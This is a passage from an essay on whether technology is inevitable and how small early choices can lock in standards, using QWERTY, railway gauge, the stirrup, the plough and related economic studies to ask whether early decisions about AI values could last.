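Drago also objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim from technology in general to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because they can always say that something people chose not to develop wasn't decisive. They could answer this by naming the decisive technologies in advance, including full automation, and saying how long their adoption may be delayed. If several rival states could automate nearly all work and still declined to after 50 years, the theory would have failed. Verfassungsblog's *Paths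 Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a strategically promising technology that many had thought inevitable. Those cases count against the narrower claim only if the advantage would have been quick and overwhelming, which is hard to establish for something nobody built.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it for years when it couldn't compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. A determinist would say that renewables spread when they became cheap, as the theory predicts, and that the subsidies only made this happen sooner.

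### What inevitability leaves open

Evidence that somebody else would have built a technology doesn't show that its date, first owner or details were fixed. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy suspects that major types of technology eventually appear in some form, but thinks people can greatly affect their timing, order and details.

One of his reasons is that new technologies often combine old ones, and there are far too many combinations for anyone to try them all. The 1,550 technologies in the historical tech tree can form about 1.2 million pairs and nearly 620 million groups of three. Researchers explore only some of these, often haphazardly, and designs that get an early lead tend to extend it, as Stephenson's railway gauge did. However, Clancy notes that very few combinations may be useful, and that people can discover the same law of nature by many routes.

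Barnett and colleagues accept that the timing is open. They say the real choice is whether to hasten automation, and they want to hasten it because they expect it to bring medical cures and great abundance. A company could therefore believe its goal is inevitable and still recruit people to reach it sooner. This answers one of Drago's complaints, that a company which truly believed this wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

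A 20-year delay to a technology hardly matters after a thousand years if everything else stays the same, but it could matter a great deal if it changes which technology arrives first. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a proposal to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that make people safer, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. Suppose an engineered disease and its vaccine are both certain to exist by 2060. If the disease comes ten years before the vaccine, millions of people could die whom an earlier vaccine might have saved.

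Being first to develop a technology has often mattered less than expected. Germany flew the first jet aircraft, in 1939, and still lost the war. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 but gained little permanent control from them. AI might be different if the leading system speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking. In that case, a small technical change that let one company finish a month earlier might alter the long run by changing who won, even if its rival would have built an almost identical machine. Whether a lead would grow depends on how AI progress works, which can't be determined from the history of earlier technologies such as jet engines.

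For AI character, the details of these cases matter most. Hall and Héroult arrived at the same process for making aluminium, down to the choice of solvent, presumably because chemistry gave them few good alternatives. Writing allowed more variation. Different civilisations wrote on clay, papyrus, bamboo and bark paper, and used quite different scripts. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that the Aztecs and the Spanish had different languages, customs and gods. An AI system's views on honesty, obedience or the treatment of dissidents seem more like those customs than like irrigation, which both societies had. So a comparison meant to show that societies have little choice may also show that their values can vary widely at a similar level of technology.

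Even so, it might be impossible to use that freedom well. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, argues that a technology can transform the world without giving anyone leverage over the future. He says it is very hard to imagine what anyone working early on electricity, the steam engine, the wheel or steel could have done to produce a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the Industrial Revolution to go well for people today would have had little idea where to begin. People in 1780 could still have affected the present, but Garfinkel thinks it is unclear how they could have done so on purpose.

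AI also differs from his examples in that its developers have to decide, even if only by default, whether it should obey a general planning a coup, which no designer of a steam engine had to do. Garfinkel thinks very few past decisions have lasted for centuries. The clearest exceptions he finds are choices about the major religions, some of which have lasted for thousands of years.

A determinist can point out that competition eventually displaced the Aztec religion. Spain and its local allies conquered the Aztec capital in 1521, and most Mexicans are still Christian five centuries later. But the conquest owed a great deal to steel, smallpox and those allies, and probably much less to any practical advantage of Christian doctrine. Christianity spread with the conquerors, and an AI system's values could spread in the same way, because the system that happened to have them was faster or cheaper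 than its rivals.

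## How a small early lead can fix a technical standard

When two designs work equally well, often only one survives. The usual explanation is increasing returns, which can make a chance lead grow until hardly anyone wants the alternative. A minor choice about an AI system could become hard to reverse in the same way if, for example, users came to expect every assistant to behave like the one they already knew.

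### How much one early choice can matter

The simplest model of this process is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

Suppose the first ball is red, so that the urn now holds two red balls and one black. The next ball is red with probability 2/3, which would raise the share of red to 3/4, and black with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 1/2. The expected share of red after the next draw is therefore

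2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

which is the same as the current share. This holds at every later step too, so the first draw moves the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3, and on average nothing that happens afterwards pulls it back.

Suppose that after 100 draws the urn holds 51 balls of each colour. One more red ball brings the share of red to 52/103, or about 50.5 per cent, so this draw moves the expected final share by only half a percentage point. It raises the chance that red ends up in the majority from 50 to about 54 per cent, whereas a red first draw raises it from 50 to 75 per cent.

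The share of red in the urn eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, so the urn doesn't produce a standard. For one colour to take over, the reinforcement has to be stronger. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, so that two red balls and one black give red a 4/5 chance instead of 2/3. After a single red draw, there is then a better than even chance that every later draw will be red, compared with zero chance in the ordinary urn.

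The economist W. Brian Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski proved a general result of this kind in the early 1980s. David (1985) explains in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that if increasing returns have no upper limit, the share of one colour will approach 100 per cent with probability 1. Nobody can say in advance which colour it will be, because that depends mostly on the order of the first few draws.

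### Arthur's two technologies

People choosing a technology have tastes, which balls do not. Arthur built a model that allows for this, and Puffert gives a version with numbers. Half of the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and they arrive in random order. A buyer gets 10 from the favourite or 8 from the other one, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer who chose the same technology. A buyer who prefers B would face these choices:

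| Earlier buyers of A | Earlier buyers of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 | B |
| 30 | 20 | 11 | 12 | B |
| 50 | 30 | 13 | 13 | Either |
| 80 | 50 | 16 | 15 | A |

As long as neither technology is far ahead, everyone buys the one they prefer, and the lead rises and falls at random. Once A leads by more than 20, even people who prefer B buy A, so nobody buys B again.

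If a buyer who faces a tie sticks with the favourite, the contest ends when one side leads by 21, which takes 441 buyers on average. With a lead of *d*, the chance that A wins is (21 + *d*)/42, so the first buyer of A raises it from 50 per cent to about 52.4 per cent. Unlike in the urn, each later purchase shifts the chance by the same 2.4 percentage points until one side has won, after which buyers' tastes have no effect. One ordinary purchase is never likely to decide the outcome, but a company could make A certain to win by giving away 21 copies at the start.

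The result depends on how large the bonus for popularity can grow. If it stopped growing at 1, it could never outweigh the difference of 2 between a buyer's favourite and the alternative, and both technologies would survive.

Neither outcome in this model is better for everyone, but Arthur used a second set of numbers to show that a market could also settle on the worse technology. In this version, all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier buyer of A, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier buyer of B. The first buyer chooses A because 10 is more than 4. That raises A to 10.1 and leaves B at 4, so the next buyer also chooses A, as does everyone after that. After 90 buyers, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead. Chance plays no part in this version, so it doesn't show how a small accident could decide which technology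 wins.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that somebody could make money by fixing the problem. Suppose a company owns B and pays each early buyer just enough to make it as attractive as A. With Arthur's numbers, it would pay the first buyer 6, the second 5.7 and so on, 63 in total. After 20 sales B needs no subsidy, and the company could charge the next 80 buyers up to 948 in total for B's advantage over A. By this argument, an inferior standard should survive only if replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth.

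Puffert accepts much of this reasoning, but notes that Arthur assumed nobody owned either technology. The company must also know in advance that B will eventually be worth 31. People who choose a new technique rarely know what it will be worth later, and a market can settle on one technology before they find out.

### The same songs in eight worlds

History happens only once, so it is hard to know whether a successful product would succeed again if events were rerun. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several histories in parallel. Their Music Lab project recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

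The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else was randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world offered the same songs, all starting with no downloads, and random assignment made the participants alike on average. The worlds differed only in who happened to arrive, the order they arrived in, and the resulting download counts. The total of 14,341 participants covers two experiments, each with its own eight worlds and independent group. Each world had about 700 people, according to Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

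Seeing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Quality still mattered, if measured by how well a song did when people chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

The two experiments also differed in a small technical detail. In the first, the website arranged the songs in a grid, randomly ordered for each visitor. In the second, it listed them in one column with the most downloaded at the top. Participants had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost a 50 per cent chance in the second. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs get equal shares and close to 1 when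 one song gets everything. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second.

Sorting a list is a quick, minor design choice, but here it seems to have made the whole market more unequal. It had little effect on which songs tended to do well, as shown by the correlation of 0.93 between a song's average rank across the worlds of one experiment and its average rank in the other. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran one experiment after the other, and women made up 36 per cent of participants in the first and 74 per cent in the second.

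Salganik and Watts later repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants. Success was again more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts, but it seemed more predictable than with the younger group. They suspect this is because the new participants listened to about twice as many songs each, so fewer good ones went unnoticed.

### Whether a false lead lasts

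An accidental lead is more worrying if it can keep a bad option on top. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this with 12,207 participants by falsifying song rankings. After a period of normal operation, they inverted the chart in two worlds. The most popular song swapped its position and displayed download count with the least popular, the second with the forty-seventh, and so on.

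At first, people downloaded the falsely promoted songs more often than their quality would justify. But in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a reanalysis of the experiment, van de Rijt (2019) found that the better songs then started to recover. The swap favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the worse song's advantage shrank before the experiment ended. The song that had been top before the swap was at the greatest disadvantage, since people had to scroll to the end of the list to find it. Among the second half of those who took part after the swap, it still beat the song that had replaced it, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

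An early lead grows if the next person's chance of choosing the option is greater than the option's share so far, and shrinks if it is smaller. In the Polya urn the two are equal, so an accidental lead lasts but doesn't grow. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose song A over song B without knowing what others chose, but by accident 95 per cent of the first listeners chose it. If a second group of the same size gives equal weight to its own taste and the crowd's, 55 per cent of it will choose A. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's overall share to 75 per cent. As the share falls, fewer of the later listeners choose A, until it is back at 15 per cent.

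Van de Rijt found signs of this correction in the original experiment too. He compared each world's song ranking with the independent group's, separately for the first and second halves of the downloads. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds, and by the second half it was nearly as close as random variation would allow. Salganik and Watts had concluded that a longer experiment would probably not have given very different results, but their graphs tracked cumulative market shares, which change slowly because every early download stays in the total.

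He then ran his own experiment with seven contests, each between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two election candidates. Each contest had enough participants for the result to settle. The option people preferred when choosing independently won every time, even though he had given the other a false lead.

Popularity may have changed people's tastes less than the word "influence" suggests. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) modelled the original data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. An overlooked song could therefore recover once enough people had listened to it.

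Songs can easily recover from an unlucky start, because a person who likes an unpopular song loses nothing by downloading it. Van de Rijt excludes technologies whose value depends on how many others use them. A railway company that chose an unusual gauge couldn't run its trains on its neighbours' tracks, however good the gauge was. Music Lab shows that accidents can affect what becomes popular, but it can't show how long those effects last when people need compatible technology.

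### How typists and typewriters came to match

The QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters of its top row, is the best-known example of a standard supposedly adopted by accident. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, and two friends applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, and the bars tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The paper hid the point where the bars struck, so a typist might not notice a jam until the machine had printed a whole row of the same letter. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 his partner James Densmore persuaded E. Remington and Sons, an arms manufacturer, to make the machine.

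Sales were poor, and David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon found ways to avoid the jams, some by doing without the bars, and several sold typewriters with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the leading makers of these machines also began to offer QWERTY.

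David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Its first teachers developed it on Remington's keyboard. He names three conditions that together fixed the standard. One is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system have to match. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire typists trained on its layout, and that training was more useful to typists if many offices had machines with the same layout.

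Another condition was economies of scale, meaning that a layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more students had a reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave more offices a reason to buy the machines. David also thinks expectations could have magnified a very small lead, since people would want the layout they believed everyone else was about to choose.

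The third condition is that investments are hard to reverse. Retraining a typist cost more than rearranging the keys on a typewriter, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

Puffert, who helped David research his article, thinks this mechanism is plausible but the evidence for it incomplete. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, in which case a rival layout would have faced no shortage of typists, but they didn't show that manufacturers did so in the years when QWERTY became dominant. David showed that independent schools and manuals taught touch typing on QWERTY first, but nobody has measured how much of the training came from them and how much from manufacturers.

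### Three separate questions about QWERTY

Much of the dispute comes from running together whether the layout was an accident, whether it is inferior and why it has lasted.

On Sholes's machine the metal bars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, infer that Sholes deliberately gave neighbouring bars to letters that rarely occur together. Kay, an economist, counted how often two letters with neighbouring bars came together within a word in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of 145,000 words. With QWERTY it happened 146 times. On the same machine, the Dvorak layout, which August Dvorak and William Dealey designed in the 1930s, would have produced 2,358 such pairs, about 16 times as many. An alphabetical layout would have produced even more.

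The count is good evidence of design, though it isn't a fair test of Dvorak's layout, which he made for a different kind of machine. Galbraith and Kay also argue that Sholes and Densmore kept their design principle as a trade secret. In about 600 letters and other documents, they found only a few minor references to the key arrangement, which they attribute to secrecy. The inventors might equally have said little about it because they thought it unimportant. In November 1872 Densmore wrote to his stepson on a machine with the new layout and reported that the change made "but little or no difference", although he thought it better to have all the machines alike.

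This contradicts David less than it might seem to. He also said that Sholes had rearranged the keys to prevent jams. In his account, the accident was that touch typing developed on QWERTY when other layouts were available and jams were becoming avoidable. Galbraith and Kay reply that QWERTY worked so well that it helped Remington's machine succeed, so its early lead owed something to merit. But that merit can't explain why companies whose typewriters had no bars to jam also started offering QWERTY. The large number of typists trained on it explains this much better.

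It is harder to settle whether QWERTY is inferior. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that retraining a typist on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. He also quoted an Apple advertisement claiming that the layout let people type 20 to 40 per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found the experiments unreliable. Galbraith and Kay report that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak himself conducted the Navy's 1944 study and stood to earn licence fees if the government adopted his patented design.

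In a 1956 trial for the US government, Earl Strong found that typists using Dvorak's layout were less accurate than those using the standard one, and he advised against switching. Galbraith and Kay call this study carefully controlled and unbiased. But it had only 20 participants, and they criticise other early studies for small samples. They also point out that typing is faster when the hands alternate, and argue that QWERTY is better than Dvorak at making them do so. Their comparison used the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common three-letter groups in English, which is a narrow basis for ranking the layouts overall.

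Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, estimates that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than Dvorak and other alternatives. QWERTY is probably slightly worse for skilled typists, but by much less than Dvorak's supporters claimed.

A small disadvantage may not be worth removing. Suppose somebody types for an hour each working day and a better layout would save 5 per cent of that time. That is three minutes a day, or 12 hours over a year of 240 working days. If retraining took 40 hours, the person would need more than three years to break even, and would still struggle with other people's keyboards in the meantime.

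Galbraith and Kay think QWERTY has lasted because most people are not trained typists and gain little from extra speed, and they say it should no longer count as an example of path dependence. Almost nobody moves away from QWERTY, even though software now lets anyone rearrange a computer keyboard. This is weaker evidence for their view than it looks, because people who switch no longer have to buy a new machine but still have to learn a new layout.

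Their explanation is also compatible with David's. Suppose typing schools in 1890 had taught everybody the Ideal keyboard. If small gains are never worth the trouble of switching, people would still be using Ideal today for the same reasons, and QWERTY would be a curiosity. France and Germany have kept slightly different layouts, AZERTY and QWERTZ, for generations. Galbraith and Kay themselves found that Sholes could have swapped a few letters, such as V and J, without causing many more jams. If he had swapped those two, they would probably still be swapped today.

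Liebowitz and Margolis mainly asked whether QWERTY was a market failure, meaning an outcome that people could profitably have corrected. It probably isn't one. But a choice can have a lasting effect even when nobody would gain by reversing it, so QWERTY's early history may still have mattered.

### The width of a railway

Railway gauge is the better documented case, because we have a record of what might well have happened instead. When George Stephenson competed for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, his rivals proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, 9½ inches wider than his. Stephenson won, the line opened in 1830, and early railway builders in Europe and North America took it as their model. Puffert thinks that if the rival team had won, or if Stephenson had got his early experience on almost any other mining tramway, the worldwide history of gauge would have been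 different, "perhaps far different".

Other regions provide something like the parallel worlds of Music Lab. In the late 1830s locomotive builders found Stephenson's gauge too cramped for more powerful engines, and engineers in several parts of the world chose wider tracks. Changes in locomotive design soon removed most of the advantage of wider tracks. By the 1860s engineers in rugged country were choosing narrow tracks, which could follow sharper curves and so needed fewer bridges and tunnels. As a result of these temporary fashions, Australia and Argentina each still have three regional standards, and trains from France meet a different gauge at the Spanish border.

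These regions differed in terrain and in when they built their railways, so they were not a controlled experiment. But engineers disagreed about gauge at every date, so the gauge of a new region often depended on who happened to be in charge. After that, almost every new line copied the lines it connected to. The gauge outlasted the original track and trains because new rails had to fit the existing wheels, and new wheels had to fit the existing rails.

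The railways also show how far people can correct a lock-in. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, but companies agreed on one fairly quickly once customers wanted to send goods across the continent. Britain's Great Western Railway kept a different gauge for over half a century before giving it up in 1892. Spain has not converted, because the estimated cost was 5 billion dollars. Wherever a region has settled on one gauge, it has chosen one of the earliest. People have reduced the variety of gauges but have never reconsidered which width would be best.

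Even railway engineers who would prefer a wider gauge don't think the gains would justify the cost of converting. Differences between gauges have caused more trouble than the width of any one gauge, because passengers and freight have to change trains where the tracks don't match.

### How much the standards changed anything else

A small choice set the track width of more than half the world's railways, and another probably set the order of the letters on most keyboards. Both standards have lasted well over a century, but it is much less clear that either choice changed society in any other way.

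With a different keyboard, people would presumably have written much the same letters, contracts and novels, a few per cent faster or slower. The story of QWERTY may have had more influence than the keyboard itself, because economists have used it to argue that markets can't be trusted to choose the right technology. Galbraith and Kay cite Peter Lewin, who thinks QWERTY's supposed inferiority affected debates on competition law.

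Railways changed how people lived and traded, but they would also have done so with a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. A break of gauge at a border can discourage trade or delay an invading army, so the pattern of gauges might have affected some national economies or a military campaign. Puffert measures the effects on operating efficiency and the cost of conversion, which wouldn't reveal that kind of influence. His evidence doesn't support claims as large as those historians have made for stirrups and ploughs.

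A standard may also disappear along with the technology that uses it. Sony designed its Betamax video cassette to be compact, while JVC chose a longer playing time for VHS. For some years a Betamax cassette couldn't hold a whole game of American football, which probably helped VHS take an early lead. That lead grew as distributors backed the system they expected to win and video shops stocked more films on VHS. VHS won completely, but hardly anybody uses either system now.

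The keyboard layout and the railway gauge may have lasted partly because little depends on them. People will tolerate a layout that wastes three minutes of their day, but they would have much more reason to replace a standard that did serious harm. If so, the small choices most likely to persist would tend to be the ones that matter least, which would weaken the case that such a choice could redirect civilisation.

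British coal wagons are a partial exception. In the early twentieth century the railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, most of which belonged to collieries and other owners. The historian Peter Scott estimates that replacing them with larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But no railway could gain much until most of the old wagons had gone, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The problem was well known, and the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the wagons in 1915. They remained in use until the government nationalised the mines and the railways after the Second World War.

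## Small inventions said to have changed whole societies

The coal wagons cost British industry a lot of money, but nobody has suggested that they changed who ruled Britain. Historians and economists have claimed effects that large for other simple pieces of equipment. If even one of these claims is right, it is much better evidence than QWERTY that a small technical choice can redirect a civilisation.

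### The stirrup and feudalism

In 1962 the American historian Lynn White argued in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* that the stirrup led to feudalism in western Europe. Under feudalism, a lord granted land to a vassal, who in return swore loyalty and fought for him, usually on horseback. Many historians now doubt that the word describes a single system, but in White's day the origin of feudalism was one of the main problems in medieval history.

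White argued that the stirrup braced a rider in the saddle, so he could hold a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it, which historians call mounted shock combat. According to Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, White believed that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw this possibility in the 730s, before his contemporaries, and quickly built up his cavalry. Horsemen were expensive because they had to raise and keep warhorses, so in White's account Martel gave them land in return for their service, and his successors spread both stirrups and feudalism over much of Europe within two generations.

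Most of this came from an earlier German historian, Heinrich Brunner, who thought that war with Muslim armies from Spain had forced Martel to expand his cavalry. White doubted that the threat was serious enough, so he needed another cause for the social revolution and proposed the stirrup. His argument depended on ruling out other possible causes, and critics soon suggested some he had not considered.

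Peter Sawyer attacked the thesis in a 1963 review written with Rodney Hilton, and accused White of technical determinism. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach examined the argument point by point and found that Martel's armies made little use of the stirrup. The military historian Matthew Bennett later judged from pictures that western Europeans did not use it until at least a century later than White's thesis would need, which would mean the stirrup came into use after the change it supposedly caused.

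Experiments have challenged the next step in the argument, that riders needed stirrups for shock combat. Roman cavalry saddles had four horns that held the rider in place. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed one from archaeological finds, and the historian Ann Hyland tested it on her own horse. Hemming regards their work as conclusive proof that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the force of lance blows and found that stirrups added less than 30 per cent. Later improvements to saddles and lance rests doubled the energy that reached the target.

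Riders who had stirrups didn't necessarily fight in the new way. The Bayeux Tapestry, from about 1080, shows Norman horsemen with stirrups, but many of them are throwing their lances or stabbing overhand. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups but didn't use them against the Normans at Hastings.

The last steps of White's argument led from cavalry to land grants. In *The Stirrup Controversy*, Sloan (1994) objects that the Goths had fought successfully on horseback for centuries without stirrups, and that armies outside France used armoured cavalry with stirrups without their societies becoming feudal. Some military historians think feudalism grew out of the need for local defence against Viking and Magyar raids, which mostly came after Martel's time. The causation may also have run the other way, with Frankish leaders already relying on small bands of strong retainers and giving them the best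 weapons available.

White has had one prominent defender, Alex Roland. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016), Roland argued in 2003 that critics had largely misread White as a determinist and missed his careful qualifications. White did write that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to go through it. But he also made the stronger claim that few inventions had had "so catalytic an influence on history" as the stirrup. And if the Byzantines and the Anglo-Saxons had the same opportunity, the cause of feudalism must lie largely in whatever made the Franks take it.

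Even if White were right about everything, the stirrup would be an awkward example of a small technical change. The object was simple, but reorganising an army and giving away so much land were large decisions, which White says Martel made because he saw how much the stirrup mattered. The Franks could have kept fighting on foot or relied on better saddles, though they probably couldn't have kept the stirrup out of Europe for long, since several historians credit the Avars and Lombards with introducing it there.

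White's version still circulates. Hemming quotes a 2021 edition of a respected undergraduate textbook that credits the stirrup with a new reliance on cavalry and a new class of full-time fighters. She separates the claim that riders need stirrups to stay in the saddle, which experiments could refute, from the broader question of how feudal institutions arose, which historians are still investigating.

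### Ploughs and women's work

Hilton's half of the 1963 review dealt with another of White's examples, the heavy plough, which White thought had helped to transform farming in northern Europe. Economists have since linked ploughs to the share of women who have jobs today.

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that where people farmed with ploughs, men came to do most of the work in the fields and women stayed closer to home. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, because somebody has to pull the plough or control the animal that does. A woman can also stop hoeing to look after a child, whereas a plough team is harder to stop and more dangerous to have children near. People then came to see this division of work as natural, and they still saw it that way after they had stopped farming.

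Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the idea using the Ethnographic Atlas, a database describing 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. It has data on plough use for 1,156 of these groups, 159 of which had the plough. The researchers estimated the share of each country's people whose ancestors had used ploughs by matching the groups to 7,612 present-day languages and combining a map of those languages with a map of the world's population.

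Women did less of the farm work in the plough societies, as Boserup had supposed. After adjusting for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies, the share of women in the labour force is 12.4 percentage points lower in a country where everyone has plough-using ancestors than in one where nobody does. The average share across all countries is about 51 per cent. For a more typical difference in ancestry, one standard deviation, the gap is 5.85 points. Women in countries with a plough tradition also own fewer firms and hold fewer seats in parliament.

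The causation could run the other way, if societies that already kept women at home were readier to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughs help with some crops more than others. Wheat, barley and rye benefit greatly because they need a lot of ground prepared quickly. Sorghum and millet benefit much less, though they give similar yields and people eat them in similar ways. Whether the land suits one group of cereals or the other therefore predicts which societies adopted the plough. When the researchers used only the part of plough use that the land predicts, their results were consistent with the original ones.

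This method, known as instrumental variables, works only if the land affects gender roles solely through the plough. Land suited to wheat might also have encouraged larger states or different kinds of inheritance. The researchers adjusted for temperature, rainfall, soil depth and slope, but these adjustments can't rule out every other route.

They also compared children of immigrants in Europe and the United States who had grown up under the same laws and in the same job markets. Those whose families came from plough cultures held less equal views about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work. This suggests that the plough's effect persists partly because parents pass on their beliefs about gender, although it doesn't prove that the plough created those beliefs.

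The size of the effect depends heavily on who is compared with whom. Each figure below is the estimated difference in women's participation between people with and without a plough ancestry:

| Comparison | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Between countries | −12.4 |
| Between districts, within continents | −17.7 |
| Between districts, within countries | −0.2 |
| Between ethnic groups in the same district, eight countries | −4.0 |

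The third figure is indistinguishable from zero. Alesina and colleagues think this is partly because the survey didn't record people's ethnicity, so they had to guess it from where people lived. In the same survey, attitudes to women's work and leadership still varied with ancestry within countries. The fourth figure is more trustworthy because it comes from census records of about 4.5 million women whose ethnicity is known, but it is only about a third as large as the difference between countries.

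Even the largest of these effects is smaller than some recent changes. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose 21 points, from 25 to 46 per cent, although most Americans have plough-using ancestors. Alesina and colleagues found a similar gap between plough and non-plough countries in the 1950s and 1960s, so the gap may have persisted while participation changed overall. An old technical choice could affect a society for centuries and still matter less than what each generation does. In this study, ancestral plough use accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between countries in women's participation.

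The plough was a whole way of farming that villages took up over many generations, so it wasn't a small change, and no small group of people chose it. The evidence that it was a cause is also in tension with the idea that it was a choice. The instrumental variable works because soil and climate strongly influenced who adopted the plough, and the stronger that influence was, the less room people had to choose otherwise.

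### When neighbours look alike

The plough study is part of a large body of research on "persistence", which tries to explain present-day differences by events or customs from centuries earlier. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), the economist Morgan Kelly applied basic geographical checks to 25 of these studies, all from leading journals. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time.

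Places close together tend to resemble one another in many ways. The Middle East and North Africa, for example, have a long history of plough farming and few women in paid work, but these two facts may have separate explanations. A researcher who counts 15 or 20 countries in the region as separate pieces of evidence can mistake a single coincidence for a general historical pattern.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, use a simulation to show how misleading this can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two random numbers, one standing for its history and the other for its present. The two sets of numbers were unrelated, but within each set nearby towns had similar values. Ordinary methods should find a significant relationship about 5 per cent of the time, but they found one 38 per cent of the time. With clustering this strong,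 250 towns provide about as much information about an average as 12 independent ones would.

The two economists then tested 30 persistence studies, including the one on ploughs. They replaced the real plough data with fake data that had similar geographic clustering. With the original method, 30 per cent of the fake datasets gave significant results. A significant result from a method with that error rate is weak evidence. If the method detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time, a significant result is less than three times as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't. With an error rate of 5 per cent, it would be 16 times as likely.

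The real plough data passed the test, as only about 3 per cent of the fakes produced as strong a result. Broad regional patterns were a bigger problem, because region and distance from the equator together explain 63 per cent of the variation in plough use between countries. When Conley and Kelly adjusted for both, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance rose from under 0.1 per cent to 4.5 per cent. When they allowed for more flexible geographical patterns, it rose to 28 per cent, or 18 per cent with a different way of handling the clustering. They also excluded Iceland and Djibouti as outliers at that stage, so geography may not account for all of the change.

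Only two of the 30 studies had results that remained significant at the 5 per cent level under the full method, and neither is about a technical change. One links the Spanish Inquisition to local incomes today, and the other links how much people trust one another to folk tales in which tricksters are punished.

There are some good defences of the plough study. If ploughs did shape the attitudes of a whole region, adjusting for region removes part of the true effect along with the coincidences. Conley and Kelly also tested only one calculation from each paper, and they warn that the others may hold up better. The census comparison seems most likely to do so. Women in the same district share a climate, a government and a local job market, so broad differences between world regions can't explain why those with plough-using ancestors work less. However, the comparison rests on 150 ethnic groups,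 which may differ in religion or much else besides their ancestors' tools.

Conley and Kelly don't claim to have disproved any study. An effect can be real even if it can't be measured precisely with the available data. On this evidence, the plough may well have had some lasting influence on women's work, though probably much smaller than the original 12.4 points.

### Robert Moses's bridges

Any effect the plough had in keeping women at home was unintended. The best-known story about a deliberate choice concerns Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building in the mid-twentieth century. The political theorist Langdon Winner made the story famous in a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

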